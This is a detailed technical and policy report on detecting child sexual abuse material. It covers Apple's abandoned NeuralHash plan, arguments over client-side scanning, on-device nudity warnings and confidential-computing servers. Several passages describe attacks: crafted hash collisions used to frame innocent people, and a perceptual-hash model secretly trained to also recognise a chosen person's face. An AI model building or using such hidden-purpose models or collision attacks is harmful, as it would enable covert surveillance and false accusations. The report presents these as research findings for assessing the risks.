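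sarahjamielewis, in *Revisiting First Impressions*, objected that Apple hadn't said what the 100 million photos showed or how many hashes were on the list. Both matter, and Apple's margin would shrink as organizations added images to the list. If the error rate rose in proportion to the list, the list could grow about 33-fold before the measured rate reached the assumed one. Apple did say that it would keep measuring the rate and would never set the threshold too low to meet its limit.

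### When false matches come in groups

The Poisson model also assumes that false matches are independent, meaning that one doesn't change the chance of another. This isn't true of real photo libraries, because people take many pictures of the same thing.

Suppose a parent takes a burst of 30 nearly identical photos of a child. If NeuralHash gives them all the same hash, and that hash happens to be on the list, the account reaches the threshold at once. Under Apple's assumption, the chance of this is about one in a million, which is a million times Apple's limit for the whole account.

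The protocol would count the 30 photos as separate matches. Bhowmick and colleagues tie each share to a random identifier for the photo, so two photos with the same hash provide two different shares. A designer could instead tie the share to the hash, so that near-duplicates counted only once.

Smaller groups also raise the risk. In a library of one million photos made up entirely of groups of ten identical photos, three falsely matched groups would be enough to reach 30 matches. The chance of that is about 1 in 6,500, compared with 1.4 × 10^−33 if each photo matched independently. Few libraries are that repetitive, and NeuralHash often gives similar photos different hashes, so the real risk is probably much lower. But the one-in-a-trillion figure depends on how Apple handled near-duplicates, and its published explanation doesn't mention them.

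False matches can also cluster when someone takes many photos of the same kind. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found 12 false matches among their 200,000 face photos but none among the same number of pictures without people. When they heavily blurred the faces, the number of false matches rose to 270. They estimate that in a set of a million unblurred face photos, about 0.06% would share a hash with a different picture. If Apple's list contained a million portraits like these, a photographer with 50,000 similar portraits could expect about 30 false matches.

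The portrait figures are a poor estimate of how many people Apple would have wrongly flagged, because a real CSAM list isn't a collection of celebrity portraits and Apple found a far lower error rate when it tested ordinary photos against real CSAM hashes. But the figures do show that error rates can be much higher than average for some people. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel acknowledge that the threshold and human review could greatly reduce the harm.

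Someone could also deliberately alter harmless pictures to match listed hashes, and the probability calculation would then no longer apply. Apple relied on the second hash on its servers, followed by human review, to catch such pictures. Educated Guesswork's *More on Apple's Client-side CSAM Scanning* considered the threshold reasonable for accidental errors, but added that the second hash would have to be secret as well as independent, or an attacker might be able to fool both hashes.

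### What the cryptography could guarantee

If phones followed the protocol, the cryptography would keep Apple from learning anything from the vouchers about photos that didn't match, and from reading the contents of matching vouchers until the account passed the threshold. It would also hide the list from users. These protections are much stronger than a promise not to look, because Apple's staff couldn't bypass them by changing a server setting.

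The secrecy of the list depends on elliptic-curve cryptography, which a powerful quantum computer could break. Decentralized Thoughts argues that the privacy of photos that don't match depends only on ordinary encryption, which is easier to protect against such a computer. Educated Guesswork had suspected that a quantum computer could open every voucher. The equations support Decentralized Thoughts, because the phone's two random numbers leave S unpredictable even to someone who knows Q and α.

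The protocol can't prevent a modified phone from sending meaningless vouchers, which would make Apple undercount that phone's matches. Users would have to trust Apple's software to run the protocol as described.

The cryptography also can't control what is on the list, because it treats every hash alike. Educated Guesswork pointed out that Apple could add the hash of a famous digital artwork and find people who had copied it. Apple could also hide extra hashes in the rows meant for random values, although the size of the table would limit how many. Bhowmick and colleagues leave this problem to "measures implemented outside of the cryptographic protocol". In its security review, Apple assumed that the list might include images that weren't CSAM, either by mistake or because someone had forced a child safety organization to add them. The safeguards it proposed depended on outside organizations,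 auditors and reviewers.

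## Weighing the arguments over client-side scanning

Apple's plan was a form of client-side scanning, which checks content on a user's device and can disclose the result to someone else. Supporters want it mainly for services that use end-to-end encryption, where the provider can't check files on its own servers. Opponents say it would put a search tool on everyone's phone, which governments or criminals could use for other purposes. Cloud editors need it less, but several of the objections also apply to scanning on their servers.

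### The case for checking files before encryption

*Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms* (Levy and Robinson, 2022) makes the most detailed case for client-side scanning. Levy and Robinson were both senior technical officials in British intelligence and cybersecurity, though they wrote that the paper wasn't government policy. The paper starts with the company reports that encryption could put at risk. In 2021, these reports led UK police to arrest or formally interview more than 6,500 people and to protect more than 8,700 children. Levy and Robinson couldn't tell how many of these cases depended on a company's report alone.

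They also argue that a well-designed check discloses little. If the phone itself computes a photo's hash and compares it with the list, neither the photo nor the hash leaves the phone unless they match. But someone could then extract the list from the phone. If the phone sends the hash to a server instead, the list is safer, but the server could collect the hashes of common pictures and learn who is sending them. Splitting each hash between several servers would prevent this unless the servers colluded, though it would slow the service down. In all these designs, the provider learns less than if it held readable copies of everyone's files.

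The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a UK charity that maintains a list of confirmed CSAM, wants encrypted apps to block known material. Its paper *Preventing the upload of child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in E2EE environments* (2025) describes a design in which the app checks each file before encrypting it and refuses to send a match. The provider never sees the file. IWF says reports of CSAM fell by about 40%, or 6.9 million, in the year after Meta introduced end-to-end encryption on Messenger in December 2023. Some of that fall may be due to NCMEC's bundling of viral reports. Blocking alone would stop a known picture from spreading through that app, but it wouldn't bring back the reports or give the police anything to investigate.

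Survivors' groups object that the debate often leaves out the privacy of the children in abuse images. The Phoenix 11, a group of survivors whose abusers recorded the abuse, wrote that their own privacy "is violated each time" someone views, keeps or shares an image of it. They supported Apple's plan but objected to its threshold of about 30 matches, saying "one image is too many". A threshold of one would undermine Apple's attempt to protect innocent users, because a single false match would be enough to expose a photo to Apple.

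ECPAT, a network of children's rights organizations, published a letter of support, *Thank you, Apple, for showing what more is possible to protect children* (2021). In an ECPAT survey of 9,410 adults in eight European countries, cited by the Internet Watch Foundation, more than 75% considered detecting child sexual abuse at least as important as personal privacy. The result shows support for detection in general, but not necessarily on people's phones.

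### The case against searching people's devices

Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2021) argue in *Bugs in our Pockets* that client-side scanning removes the boundary between what people share and what they keep private. They point out that a server can search only the files it receives, while software on a phone might be able to search everything stored there. They also see little value in encrypting messages in transit if the phone has already searched them.

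The two sides partly disagree about what privacy means. Levy and Robinson judge a system mainly by what it is likely to disclose in practice. Abelson and colleagues object to the search itself, and say their analysis applies no matter whom the system notifies. This includes designs that only warn or stop the user, so IWF's proposal wouldn't satisfy them.

Scientists have made similar arguments in open letters about the EU's proposed CSA Regulation. They sent four between July 2023 and September 2025, and nearly 500 people signed the fourth. The latest, *Concerns of scientists and researchers Regarding the Proposed Detection Measures* (2026), had 594 signatories from 34 countries on 1 December and more than 600 by the next day, according to Castro (2026) in *Chat Control*. The signatories compare client-side scanning to putting a camera in every living room to detect domestic disputes. They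 also oppose indiscriminate scanning of messages on servers, and want scanning limited to suspects whom a judicial authority has identified.

They also consider the detectors unreliable. They write that all widely used perceptual hashes are easy to evade, and that attackers could use them to make false accusations against hundreds of thousands of people. Levy and Robinson, by contrast, cite private tests in which PhotoDNA made about one false match in 50 billion. Both claims could be true, because nobody in those tests was trying to fool the software.

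For new CSAM and grooming, the signatories see no evidence that anyone can yet build a reliable system with error rates below "a few percent". The European Commission gives a much lower figure of 0.1% for one classifier, but little evidence supports it.

### Whether governments could widen the list

In August 2021, two weeks after Apple announced its plan, rights groups warned that governments could compel it to look for images that were "objectionable for reasons other than being sexually explicit", MacRumors (2021) reported. Apple had proposed several safeguards against this in its security review:

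- It would list a hash only if child safety organizations in at least two countries had independently supplied it.
- It would include the same list in the same operating system for everyone in the world, so that it couldn't give one person or country a different list.
- It would publish a root hash, a short code computed from the whole encrypted list. Users could compare it with the code in their phone's settings, and any change to the list would change the code.
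- Its reviewers would reject any matching photos that weren't CSAM.

Apple also promised to refuse requests to add other images or to report people for having them.

These safeguards would protect well against secret tampering, for example by a dishonest employee of one child safety organization. They would be much weaker against a law ordering Apple to change the system.

Such a law could require Apple to add hashes from a national police force, even if other countries disagreed. Two governments on good terms with each other could also satisfy Apple's rule by supplying the same images. Abelson and colleagues ask what Apple would do if Russia and Belarus submitted a list.

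The single worldwide version would strengthen Apple's position, because one government's additions would go to every iPhone and other governments would have good reason to object. But a law could require a separate version for one country, and Apple had already made concessions to individual countries. It moved Chinese users' iCloud data to data centers controlled by a state-owned company, and removed a voting app linked to the opposition leader Alexei Navalny from its Russian app store.

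The root hash would reveal that a country had its own list, but couldn't prevent it. If Apple changed the worldwide list instead, users would see a new root hash, as they would after any routine update. A law could also require reviewers to report the new kinds of image, or require Apple to lower the threshold. The safeguards would make it harder for a government to widen the list secretly, but wouldn't stop it from doing so openly.

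Levy and Robinson reply that governments could already put the same pressure on organizations and companies that scan on servers. This is a good point, and outsiders would find it even harder to notice a change to a server's list. But a server can apply the wider list only to files it receives. Apple's system would have checked only photos on their way to iCloud, but Abelson and colleagues warn that a small software change could make it report photos the user never meant to upload.

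They cite China's Green Dam software as a warning. From 2009, China required it on all PCs sold in the country. Its promoters described it as a pornography filter, but it also searched for terms such as "Falun Gong", a banned spiritual movement, and reported them to the authorities. A bug also let any website a user visited take over the computer. Green Dam was a government project from the start, so it doesn't show that a company's CSAM scanner would develop the same way. On the risk of bugs, Levy and Robinson argue that the provider would write and update the scanner to the same standard as the rest of its app.

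### What an outside audit could miss

Apple planned to let outside auditors confirm that its list contained only hashes that both child safety organizations had supplied. The auditors wouldn't see the original images, so they would learn where the entries came from but not what the images showed. Levy and Robinson would let auditors examine the images as well, and would design the system to stop working if anyone replaced the published list. They acknowledge that the law currently bars auditors from seeing the images, but think governments could fix this fairly easily.

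Even a list containing only CSAM could be used to find other pictures. Abelson and colleagues describe how an attacker could alter an abuse image so that its hash also matched a photo of, say, the Tiananmen Square protests. An auditor who looked at the listed image would see only CSAM, but the system would flag the protest photo too.

The matching model could also have a hidden purpose. *Deep perceptual hashing algorithms with hidden dual purpose* (2023) describes a model trained to recognize both copies of known images, as NeuralHash does, and a chosen person's face. With one illegal-looking image added to the list for each person targeted, the system could detect ordinary photos of that person while still detecting copies of known images.

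An audit of the list would probably not uncover this, because the ability to recognize the face is in the model. The published root hash wouldn't help either, since it would match the modified list. Researchers could inspect the code on the phone, but a neural network's behavior depends on millions of numbers that are hard to interpret.

The attack works only if the model's supplier is dishonest or under pressure from a government. It was a demonstration, and isn't evidence that NeuralHash or any other real system has a hidden purpose. But because such an attack is possible, auditors would need to examine how the developer trained the model and test whether it matched different photos of the same person. The results could be hard to interpret, because NeuralHash already seems to make more false matches with faces than with other pictures. A provider could avoid much of this problem by using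 a hash such as PDQ, which follows a fixed, published calculation and doesn't need training.

### How it differs from scanning the same photo on arrival

Abelson and colleagues argue that antivirus software and ad blockers work for the owner of a device, while client-side scanning works against the owner. Levy and Robinson answer that antivirus and fraud detection tools can also incriminate the owner. They add that users benefit from a scanner that protects them from unsolicited CSAM.

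Suppose a phone scans a photo only when the user uploads it to a service that could have scanned it on arrival. The photo gets much the same check either way, and the user can avoid the check by not uploading the photo. Apple, under its design, would also learn less from the check than it could by examining the photo on its server. If nothing else changed, it would be hard to say why scanning on the phone was worse.

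Server-side and client-side scanning differ mainly in what limits them. A server can't scan a photo it never receives, even if the provider changes the server's software. A scanner on the phone skips photos that aren't being uploaded only because its developer programmed it to, and an update could change that. Users lose more if their photos are end-to-end encrypted, because the server couldn't have scanned those photos on arrival.

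Scanning on the phone also gives attackers a copy of the software to study. Within 48 hours of NeuralHash's code being published, people had made pictures with the same hash as a chosen image. Someone could send these pictures to an innocent person to get that person flagged. Levy and Robinson reply that the provider's moderators, NCMEC and the police would normally all check a match before anyone took action. Levy and Robinson also knew of no real attack on a perceptual hash system in more than a decade of widespread use.

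An attacker can also frame someone with real CSAM, without fooling a hash. Internet Policy Review's *Chat control proposes one law for two problems* reports that in 2024, prosecutors in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia declined to open about 2,300 investigations because hijackers had used the suspects' social media accounts to post abuse material. Human checks spared these people a criminal investigation, but a prosecutor had to read every referral. Scanning on a server wouldn't solve this problem, because a correct match would still implicate the account's owner.

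### Whether offenders would leave

If one app starts scanning, offenders can switch to another. Abelson and colleagues expect most people to stay where their friends are while motivated groups switch, so the scanner would mostly search people who had done nothing wrong. Apple's plan would have been particularly easy to avoid, since an offender would only have had to turn off iCloud Photos.

The available evidence suggests that offenders consider the risk of detection. IWF cites a survey of more than 30,000 online CSAM offenders by the nonprofit Protect Children Finland, which found that many chose end-to-end encrypted apps because they thought they were less likely to be caught using them. *Just in Plain Sight* (2025), a study of how people distribute CSAM on the open web, also describes offenders' use of the dark web, the file-sharing network BitTorrent and encrypted apps.

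Both sides can use this evidence. It supports the prediction that some offenders would leave a service that scanned, and IWF's claim that services without scanning attract them. It doesn't show how many would leave, or whether they would share less CSAM after leaving.

Large companies have openly scanned for CSAM for years and still find a great deal of it, so many people who share it clearly don't leave services that scan. But Levy and Robinson think many of the reports NCMEC receives are about people who have no sexual interest in children and share an image in disgust or as a misguided joke. The number of reports is therefore weak evidence of how committed offenders behave.

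Levy and Robinson accept that determined offenders could disable a scanner on their own phones. They consider this a serious weakness when two offenders exchange pictures, but not when an offender sends CSAM to a child to gain the child's trust. The child is very unlikely to have a modified app, so a scanner on the child's phone would still work. They also hope to catch people who haven't yet committed more serious crimes.

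*We Are Those Children*, a reply by the Phoenix 11 survivors to one of the scientists' letters, rejects the idea that governments shouldn't regulate because criminals will adapt. The survivors are right that a measure can be worthwhile even if some offenders escape it. But the more offenders leave a scanned service, the harder it is to justify searching everyone who stays.

### Why Apple abandoned its plan

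Apple announced the plan on 5 August 2021 and postponed it on 3 September, amid what the campaign group Fight for the Future called a "massive backlash" in *Apple delays launch of dangerous #spyPhone on-device scanning plan* (2021). In December 2022, Apple told WIRED that it wouldn't go ahead. iClarified quotes the company as saying that "children can be protected without companies combing through personal data". Apple said it would instead invest more in Communication Safety, a feature that warns children about nude images on their own devices.

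Apple gave fuller reasons in August 2023, after the Heat Initiative, a child safety group, demanded that it detect, report and remove CSAM from iCloud. MacRumors' *Apple Provides Further Clarity on Why It Abandoned Plan to Detect CSAM* (2023) reproduces the reply by Erik Neuenschwander, Apple's director of user privacy and child safety. He wrote that Apple had found no practical way to build the system without endangering users' security and privacy. He argued that scanning everyone's stored data would create new weaknesses for data thieves to exploit and could lead to a "slippery slope of unintended consequences", such as pressure to search for other content or to search encrypted messages.

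This was close to the argument Apple had rejected two years earlier, when it said its safeguards and its willingness to refuse governments would be enough. The letter didn't describe a new flaw in the cryptography, so Apple seems to have changed its mind about the risks around it. Its decision carries some weight, because Apple knew the system better than anyone and had put a lot of work into it. But Apple also had a commercial reason to drop the plan, which had damaged its reputation for privacy.

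### What changes when the provider can already read the file

The main argument for client-side scanning is that the provider can't read the files on its servers. A cloud editor can read them, so it has little reason to put a scanner on the user's phone. Scanning files when they reach the server is also harder to cheat. Levy and Robinson explain that a modified messaging app could give its scanner a harmless picture and send a different one. An editing server can check the same image it edits.

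| Objection to client-side scanning | Does it apply if an editor scans uploads on its server? |
|---|---|
| It undermines end-to-end encryption | No, because the editor has to read the file anyway |
| It could spread to other files on the device | No, because the server can't search files it doesn't receive |
| Attackers can study the detector | Less, because they can only submit images and see what happens |
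| Offenders can avoid it | Partly, because they can't disable the scanner but can use other software |
| Governments could widen the list | Yes, and outsiders are less likely to notice |
| The model could have a hidden purpose | Yes |
| It could flag innocent people, or help someone frame them | Yes |

The answers are less clear if the app uploads only part of a photo. When a user selects a stranger in a beach photo, the server may not receive enough of the picture to match the hash of the whole image. As *Just in Plain Sight* points out, cropping alone can change a hash significantly. The provider might therefore want the app to scan the full photo before it uploads the selection.

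If only part of a photo is uploaded for editing, scanning the rest on the user's device would check content the provider doesn't need and wouldn't otherwise receive, so the objections about searching people's devices would apply again. They would also apply if the provider scanned photos that the user edited entirely on the device. A provider that wants to avoid this can check only the uploaded area and the generated result, and accept that it will miss some known CSAM.

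Even if the provider scans only what it receives, someone could still widen the list. A cloud editor could adopt Apple's two-country rule, publish a root hash for each version of its list and invite outside audits. But its users couldn't check the published hash against the list in use, as iPhone users could have done on their phones, because they can't see which list the server is using. The provider would need a way to prove which list and software its servers run, which is one purpose of confidential computing.

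## Using on-device classifiers that warn or block without reporting

A phone can run a classifier on an image and then blur it, show a warning or refuse to send it, without reporting anything to the provider. Apple and Google already do this for nude images in messages, and a photo editor could do the same. This can protect children without putting innocent users at risk of an investigation, but it does little to help the police find people who collect CSAM.

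### Why a mistake costs less

If the classifier flags an image that the user is about to open or send, the app blurs it or shows a warning, and the user usually decides what to do next.

A San Francisco father lost his Google account over medical photos of his son. If a classifier on his phone had warned him that the photos seemed to show nudity, without reporting them, he could have dismissed the warning and sent them to the doctor. No reviewer would have seen or misjudged them.

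When a classifier doesn't report users, developers can accept more false positives to catch more nudity. Suppose a teenager sends and receives 20 harmless pictures a day, and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of them. The teenager would see a false warning about every five days, which is tolerable. A reporting system with the same error rate would flag 100,000 of every 10 million harmless uploads.

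The design also gives attackers less reason to fool the classifier. In its 2021 security review, Apple considered what would happen if someone sent a teenager a harmless picture altered to look explicit to the software. If the teenager chose to view it, they would see only a harmless picture.

False alarms can still drive people to turn the protection off. The Tom's Guide article *iOS 27’s safety filter was ruining my FaceTime calls* reports that Apple's filter blurred video in the middle of calls and often mistook dim lighting, shadows or a pet on someone's lap for explicit material. It also explains how to disable the filter. One writer's experience doesn't show how common these errors are, but a warning that interrupts a live call needs to be more accurate than one that covers a still picture.

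### How Apple's Communication Safety changed

Apple announced Communication Safety in August 2021, along with its plan to match iCloud photos against known CSAM. If parents turned the feature on, it would check for sexually explicit pictures that their children sent or received in Messages.

Parents of children under 13 could also ask for a notification. The child would see two warnings, and the second explained that the parents would find out if the child went ahead. The notification wouldn't include the picture, but the picture would stay on the child's phone so that the parents could check it. This option made the feature a form of client-side scanning, because someone other than the user could learn the result.

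Apple dropped the notification before the feature's general release. MacRumors' *iOS 15.2 Beta Adds Messages Communication Safety Feature for Kids* (2021) explains that the notification could have endangered children with violent or abusive parents.

Apple has since expanded the feature. In iOS 27, the 2026 version of the iPhone's software, it is on by default for users under 18, although the age varies by country. According to Apple, it covers AirDrop, FaceTime and shared albums as well as Messages, and it checks pictures a child selects to share in some apps from other companies. Apple also added detection of gore and violence (Apple, 2026).

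Teenagers can still view or send a flagged picture after the warnings. If the family has set a Screen Time passcode, a child under 13 needs a parent to enter it before viewing one. This involves parents again, but only if the child asks for help, and a frightened child can leave the picture blurred without alerting anyone.

For adults, Apple offers an optional feature called Sensitive Content Warning, which blurs incoming pictures in much the same way. Neither feature notifies Apple when its classifier flags something. But if the software detects nudity in an iMessage or a FaceTime video call, the user can report the sender. The device then sends the material to Apple, which may act against the sender's account or contact the police. A false positive doesn't lead to a report unless the user decides to make one.

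### Google's warnings and the SafetyCore complaints

Google (2024) announced Sensitive Content Warnings for Google Messages in October 2024. The feature blurs pictures that may contain nudity and asks users to confirm before they view, send or forward one. It is off by default for adults and on for younger users.

Teenagers with unsupervised accounts can turn the warnings off. Children with supervised accounts can't, but according to Google's *Sensitive content warnings for supervised users*, they can still tap "Yes, view" or swipe to send the picture. The feature gives a child time to reconsider but doesn't stop one who is determined to continue or under pressure from someone else.

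In November 2024, Android users began to notice an unfamiliar app called Android System SafetyCore. It classifies images for Google Messages, but Android Authority pointed out that Google's announcement hadn't mentioned a separate app. Google began installing it in 2024 but planned to introduce the Messages warnings gradually during 2025, according to heise online's *Android System SafetyCore*, so many people had the classifier before the feature that used it.

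Complaints increased in February 2025. Malwarebytes' *Android happy to check your nudes before you forward them* (2025) noted that Google's October security bulletin hadn't mentioned SafetyCore. Kaspersky's *Google forcing Android System SafetyCore on users to scan for nudes* reported that the app had been installed more than a billion times and had an average rating of 2.4 stars. Kaspersky knew of no privacy problems reported by experts, and thought people mainly objected to Google installing the app without warning or choice. Users could remove the app, though a later update might reinstall it.

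*Android SafetyCore* (The Hacker News, 2025) quotes Google as saying that SafetyCore doesn't perform client-side scanning and classifies content only when another app asks it to. Google's *Understanding Android System SafetyCore* adds that the company doesn't receive the images or the results, and links to public logs meant to let people verify its claims about the software.

Google's answer fits the definition of client-side scanning used here, because Google Messages shows the result only to the user. But Kaspersky notes that each app controls how SafetyCore's output is used, so another app could send the result to its own servers. An app could do the same with its own classifier, so SafetyCore doesn't create this risk. Still, a developer that promises a private check has to make sure the whole app keeps the result on the device.

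### Checking a photo before a cloud edit

An editing app could run a similar check when the user clicks "Generate", before it uploads anything. Apple's SensitiveContentAnalysis tool helps developers protect children from seeing nudity or violence, and developers could also use this kind of classifier on outgoing pictures.

Suppose a parent wants to brighten a photo of a toddler's rash. The app could warn that the photo may show nudity and that the provider scans uploads for abuse material. It could also offer to brighten the photo on the phone, which doesn't require a large AI model. The parent would get the edit, and the provider would never receive a photo that its server might wrongly flag.

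This could also make server screening more accurate. In the earlier example of 10 million uploads, a detector flagged about 10,000 harmless photos and nine illegal ones. If the warning persuaded the owners of 90% of those harmless photos to keep them on their devices, the server would flag about 1,000 harmless photos. Reviewers would see far fewer private pictures, and if offenders ignored the warning, each flag would be about ten times as likely to be correct.

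The server would still need its own check, because a modified app could skip the classifier and mark the photo as passed.

A developer also has to avoid disclosing the result by accident. If the app contacts the server before it checks the photo, the provider may notice that the user started an edit but never uploaded anything, and could guess why. A usage log that counts blocked edits for each account would reveal even more. The app should check the photo before contacting the server and leave the result out of its logs and crash reports.

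### Editing entirely on the device

If the editing model itself runs on the device, the photo doesn't have to be uploaded. The main obstacle is computing power. Google's nudity warnings work on phones with 2 GB of memory, while Photoshop's downloadable Remove model needs a Mac with 24 GB.

Accuracy is harder to compare because Google's and Apple's help pages give no error rates, though Google acknowledges that its warnings sometimes miss nudity or flag harmless pictures. A developer should test a classifier on the kinds of pictures its users edit, including family photos at the beach or in the bath.

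A local editor needs its own safeguards, since the EU's ban on nudification tools probably applies to downloadable models too. As with an online editor, the developer can train the model to refuse sexual edits, or filter requests and results. Checking the result is especially important for a tool like Remove, which takes no typed instructions, because a user could paint over someone's swimsuit to remove it.

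A skilled user could delete these filters or retrain the model to stop refusing. The provider wouldn't know, so it couldn't close the account as it could with an online tool. One compromise is to offer narrow tools on the device, such as removing small objects, and keep open-ended image generation on the server, though users would then upload more photos.

### Where private warnings fall short

Few people will modify an app, but many can ignore a warning or change a setting. These workarounds matter less when the user wants the protection. A child who receives an unwanted picture has little reason to disable the filter, but someone who collects CSAM would not turn it on.

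The classifier can also become outdated. In 2021, Apple planned to update Communication Safety's classifier only as part of the operating system. This would let security researchers inspect each version and make it harder for Apple to change the classifier secretly. But people who don't update their phones miss improvements. An iPhone running iOS 26, for example, doesn't have the gore detection that Apple added in iOS 27. A separate component like SafetyCore can be updated without a new operating system, but users may be suspicious of software that appears or changes without explanation.

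The most serious limitation is that investigators learn nothing unless someone makes a report. If an adult sends a nude picture to a child, the phone can blur it, but the sender remains free to contact other children. Apple's reporting button helps only if the child uses it, and a child who is being blackmailed may be too frightened to. A nudity classifier also doesn't determine whether a picture is illegal, so even an automatic report would need much more checking than a match with known CSAM.

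### The UK's plan to block nude images by default

The UK government wants phones to do more than warn users. MacRumors' *UK Wants All iPhones to Block Explicit Images Unless You Prove Age* (December 2025) described a proposal to stop phones displaying nudity until users proved with a biometric check or official ID that they were adults. The government had reportedly decided not to make this compulsory at that stage.

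The UK government changed course on 8 June 2026, when it gave Apple and Google three months to introduce protections or face legislation. In *Children’s phones must block nude images by September, UK says* (2026), Malwarebytes doubted that the companies could carry out the plan as easily as the government had described. Google said it was working with UK partners on "effective, privacy-preserving solutions", according to *Starmer tells Apple and Google to ban nude images on children's phones*.

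On 8 September, Culture Secretary Lisa Nandy told Parliament that both companies had made "significant commitments", including progress on blocking nude images instead of blurring them. But she said these didn't go far enough and promised a law (Hansard, *Online Safety*, 2026). The government also plans to require apps used by children to block nudity. Nandy gave no date for the law and said the government would reconsider whether it was needed if companies introduced the protections themselves.

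The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *UK to have world's strongest online child safety laws* (2026) sets out the law's principles. It must be "impossible" for anyone under 18 to take, view or send nude images, including with the camera and in other companies' apps. Filters must be on by default, and only adults who verify their age could avoid them.

*UK will force Apple and Google to block nude images for kids* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that child-safety groups support the plan, while privacy experts warn that it means scanning on the device. The case for it is strongest for pictures that children take of themselves, often because someone has manipulated or threatened them. The Internet Watch Foundation found such material in 91% of the online child sexual abuse reports it recorded in 2024. Its service for removing children's images received 394 reports involving sexual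 extortion in 2025, up from 19 in 2022, though some of that rise may reflect greater awareness of the service. Blocking the picture at the camera could prevent this kind of blackmail.

In a June debate republished by Parallel Parliament (2026), a member of the House of Lords warned that surveillance tools "never remain narrowly scoped". Baroness Lloyd, a minister, replied that the plan concerned nudity detection and that verified adults could turn it off. If the results stay on the phone, the check discloses much less than Apple's abandoned CSAM plan would have. But opponents such as Abelson and colleagues object to searching a person's device even if nobody else learns the result. Adults who want to turn the check off may also have to give a company personal information to prove their age.

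Blocking also makes false positives more harmful. A 16-year-old who needed to photograph a rash for a doctor could not get past the filter, and a parent would have to verify their age first. No classifier catches everything, so a phone can't block every nude image, and a stricter filter would refuse more harmless pictures.

### Choosing whether to warn, block or report

A commenter quoted in *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (Tsai, 2025) points out that Communication Safety aims to keep children from sending or receiving nudity, while the EU's proposed scanning rules aim to catch adults who share CSAM. A provider should therefore decide whom it wants to protect, and from whom, before it chooses a response:

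| Response | Who it protects | From whom | Cost of a false positive | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn before viewing | The person receiving a picture | People who send unwanted nude images | An extra tap | The recipient can view it anyway |
| Warn before sending | The person sending a picture of themselves | Groomers and blackmailers | An extra tap | A victim under pressure may continue |
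| Warn before a cloud edit | People with innocent private photos | A provider that might misjudge them | An extra tap, or a weaker local edit | Users may ignore it |
| Block on a child's device | The child | Groomers and blackmailers | The child can't take or send a harmless picture | It depends on knowing the user's age |
| Refuse an edit on the device | People in ordinary photos | Users who want to sexualize them | One lost edit | A skilled user can remove the filter |
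| Let the recipient report | The recipient and the sender's other targets | The sender | The provider sees a harmless picture if the recipient reports it | A frightened victim may not report |
| Screen on the server and report | Children in CSAM and those an offender may still abuse | People who upload or share CSAM | Strangers see a private photo, and the user may face a lost account or a police inquiry | It can't find files the provider never receives |

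## Processing uploads on servers the provider cannot look into

An ordinary cloud editor, such as Adobe's, gives the provider a readable copy of the photo. With confidential computing, the model still works on a readable copy, but inside server hardware designed to keep out the provider's staff and the rest of its software. Apple, Google and Meta run AI features this way. Such a server can screen photos for abuse, but it can't report what it finds unless the provider makes an exception to its promise that nobody else will see the photos.

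### How a phone checks a server before sending a photo

The most detailed account of such a system is Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a white paper that Meta last updated in October 2026. Private Processing lets WhatsApp users ask an AI model to summarize their messages, for example, without showing the messages to Meta. A photo editor built the same way would work roughly like this:

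1. When the server starts, a security processor inside its main chip computes a hash of the core software, which then checks the programs it loads. Any change to the core software changes the hash.
2. The phone contacts the server and sends a random number. The server creates a new pair of keys and keeps the private key in protected memory.
3. The security processor signs a report that covers the software's hash, the new public key and the phone's random number. This signed proof is called an attestation.
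4. The phone checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip. It also checks that the random number is its own, which rules out a copy of an old report, and that the software appears in a public log.
5. If a check fails, the phone sends nothing. Otherwise, it encrypts the photo so that only this server can decrypt it.
6. The model edits the photo in protected memory. The server encrypts the result, sends it back and keeps no copy once the session ends.

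An ordinary "https" connection proves only that the server belongs to the right company. Attestation also proves what software the server is running.

Meta also tries to avoid learning who sent a request. WhatsApp gives the server an anonymous token that proves the request comes from a real user without identifying them. While Meta's systems select a server, the phone's messages pass through a relay run by another company, Fastly, which hides the phone's internet address. Hiding the user's identity makes it hard for a dishonest employee to direct one person's requests to a server they have tampered with.

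### Why the software has to be public

Attestation identifies the software but doesn't show that it is safe. If a provider wrote a program that sent every photo to its staff, the chip would sign a valid report for that program too.

Willison (2024), a software developer, asked how a company could stop a later code change from breaking its privacy promise. Apple's answer is to publish every version of the software it uses on these servers. An iPhone sends data only to a server that can prove it is running a published version.

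A government might order a provider to copy one journalist's photos. The provider could write software to do this, but the journalist's phone would reject it unless the provider added it to the public log, where researchers might notice it. The log makes it much harder to give one person a secret version, but it can't stop a provider from publishing bad software, and researchers could miss a well-hidden flaw.

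A log of hashes is useful only if researchers can also get the software, because a hash doesn't reveal what a program does. It also matters who keeps the log. Cloudflare keeps Meta's, and Meta describes it as "a simple log" that doesn't use a Merkle tree, a structure that helps outsiders detect changes to earlier entries. Outsiders therefore have to rely more on Cloudflare's honesty.

### How the three systems compare

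| | Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Google's Private AI Compute | Meta's Private Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main hardware | Apple chips, plus Intel and NVIDIA chips in Google's data centers | AMD processors and Google's own AI chips | AMD processors and NVIDIA graphics chips |
| What outsiders can inspect | Published server software | Hashes of server programs; a summary of an outside audit | Server programs, if Meta considers the researcher eligible |
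| What users can inspect | A report of requests, which they can export | Entries in a Pixel phone's network log | A report of requests and the data sent, if they turn it on |
| Photo editing | Yes | None among the features announced at launch | None described in the white paper |

Apple gives outsiders the most help in checking its servers. It provides the software and research tools, and AppleInsider's *Apple offers Private Cloud Compute up for a security probe* reported in 2024 that Apple would pay up to $1 million for reports of the most serious flaws. Apple also commissioned an audit by Ernst & Young. Apple's *SOC 3* (2026) covers the company's controls over the system that sets up these servers, from May 2025 to April 2026.

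Google's system was harder for outsiders to check when it launched. According to Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), the phone verifies the first server it contacts, and Google's internal systems verify the servers behind it. Google published hashes of its programs and let an outside auditor examine the design. It planned to let experts inspect the attestation evidence in a later release.

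Meta lets eligible researchers examine its programs but keeps its AI models and their standing instructions private. The hashes in the log can show that a model hasn't changed, but not how it behaves. The same limit would apply to a classifier that screens uploads, because it is also a model.

Apple no longer runs Private Cloud Compute only in its own data centers. *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, which Apple published in June 2026, explains that the most demanding requests now go to servers in Google Cloud. Apple still controls the software and keeps a public ledger of the hardware. For the most sensitive components, the proof relies on security hardware from at least two independent vendors, so compromising one vendor's hardware shouldn't be enough to defeat it. Apple said it would add the full set of protections gradually over the summer.

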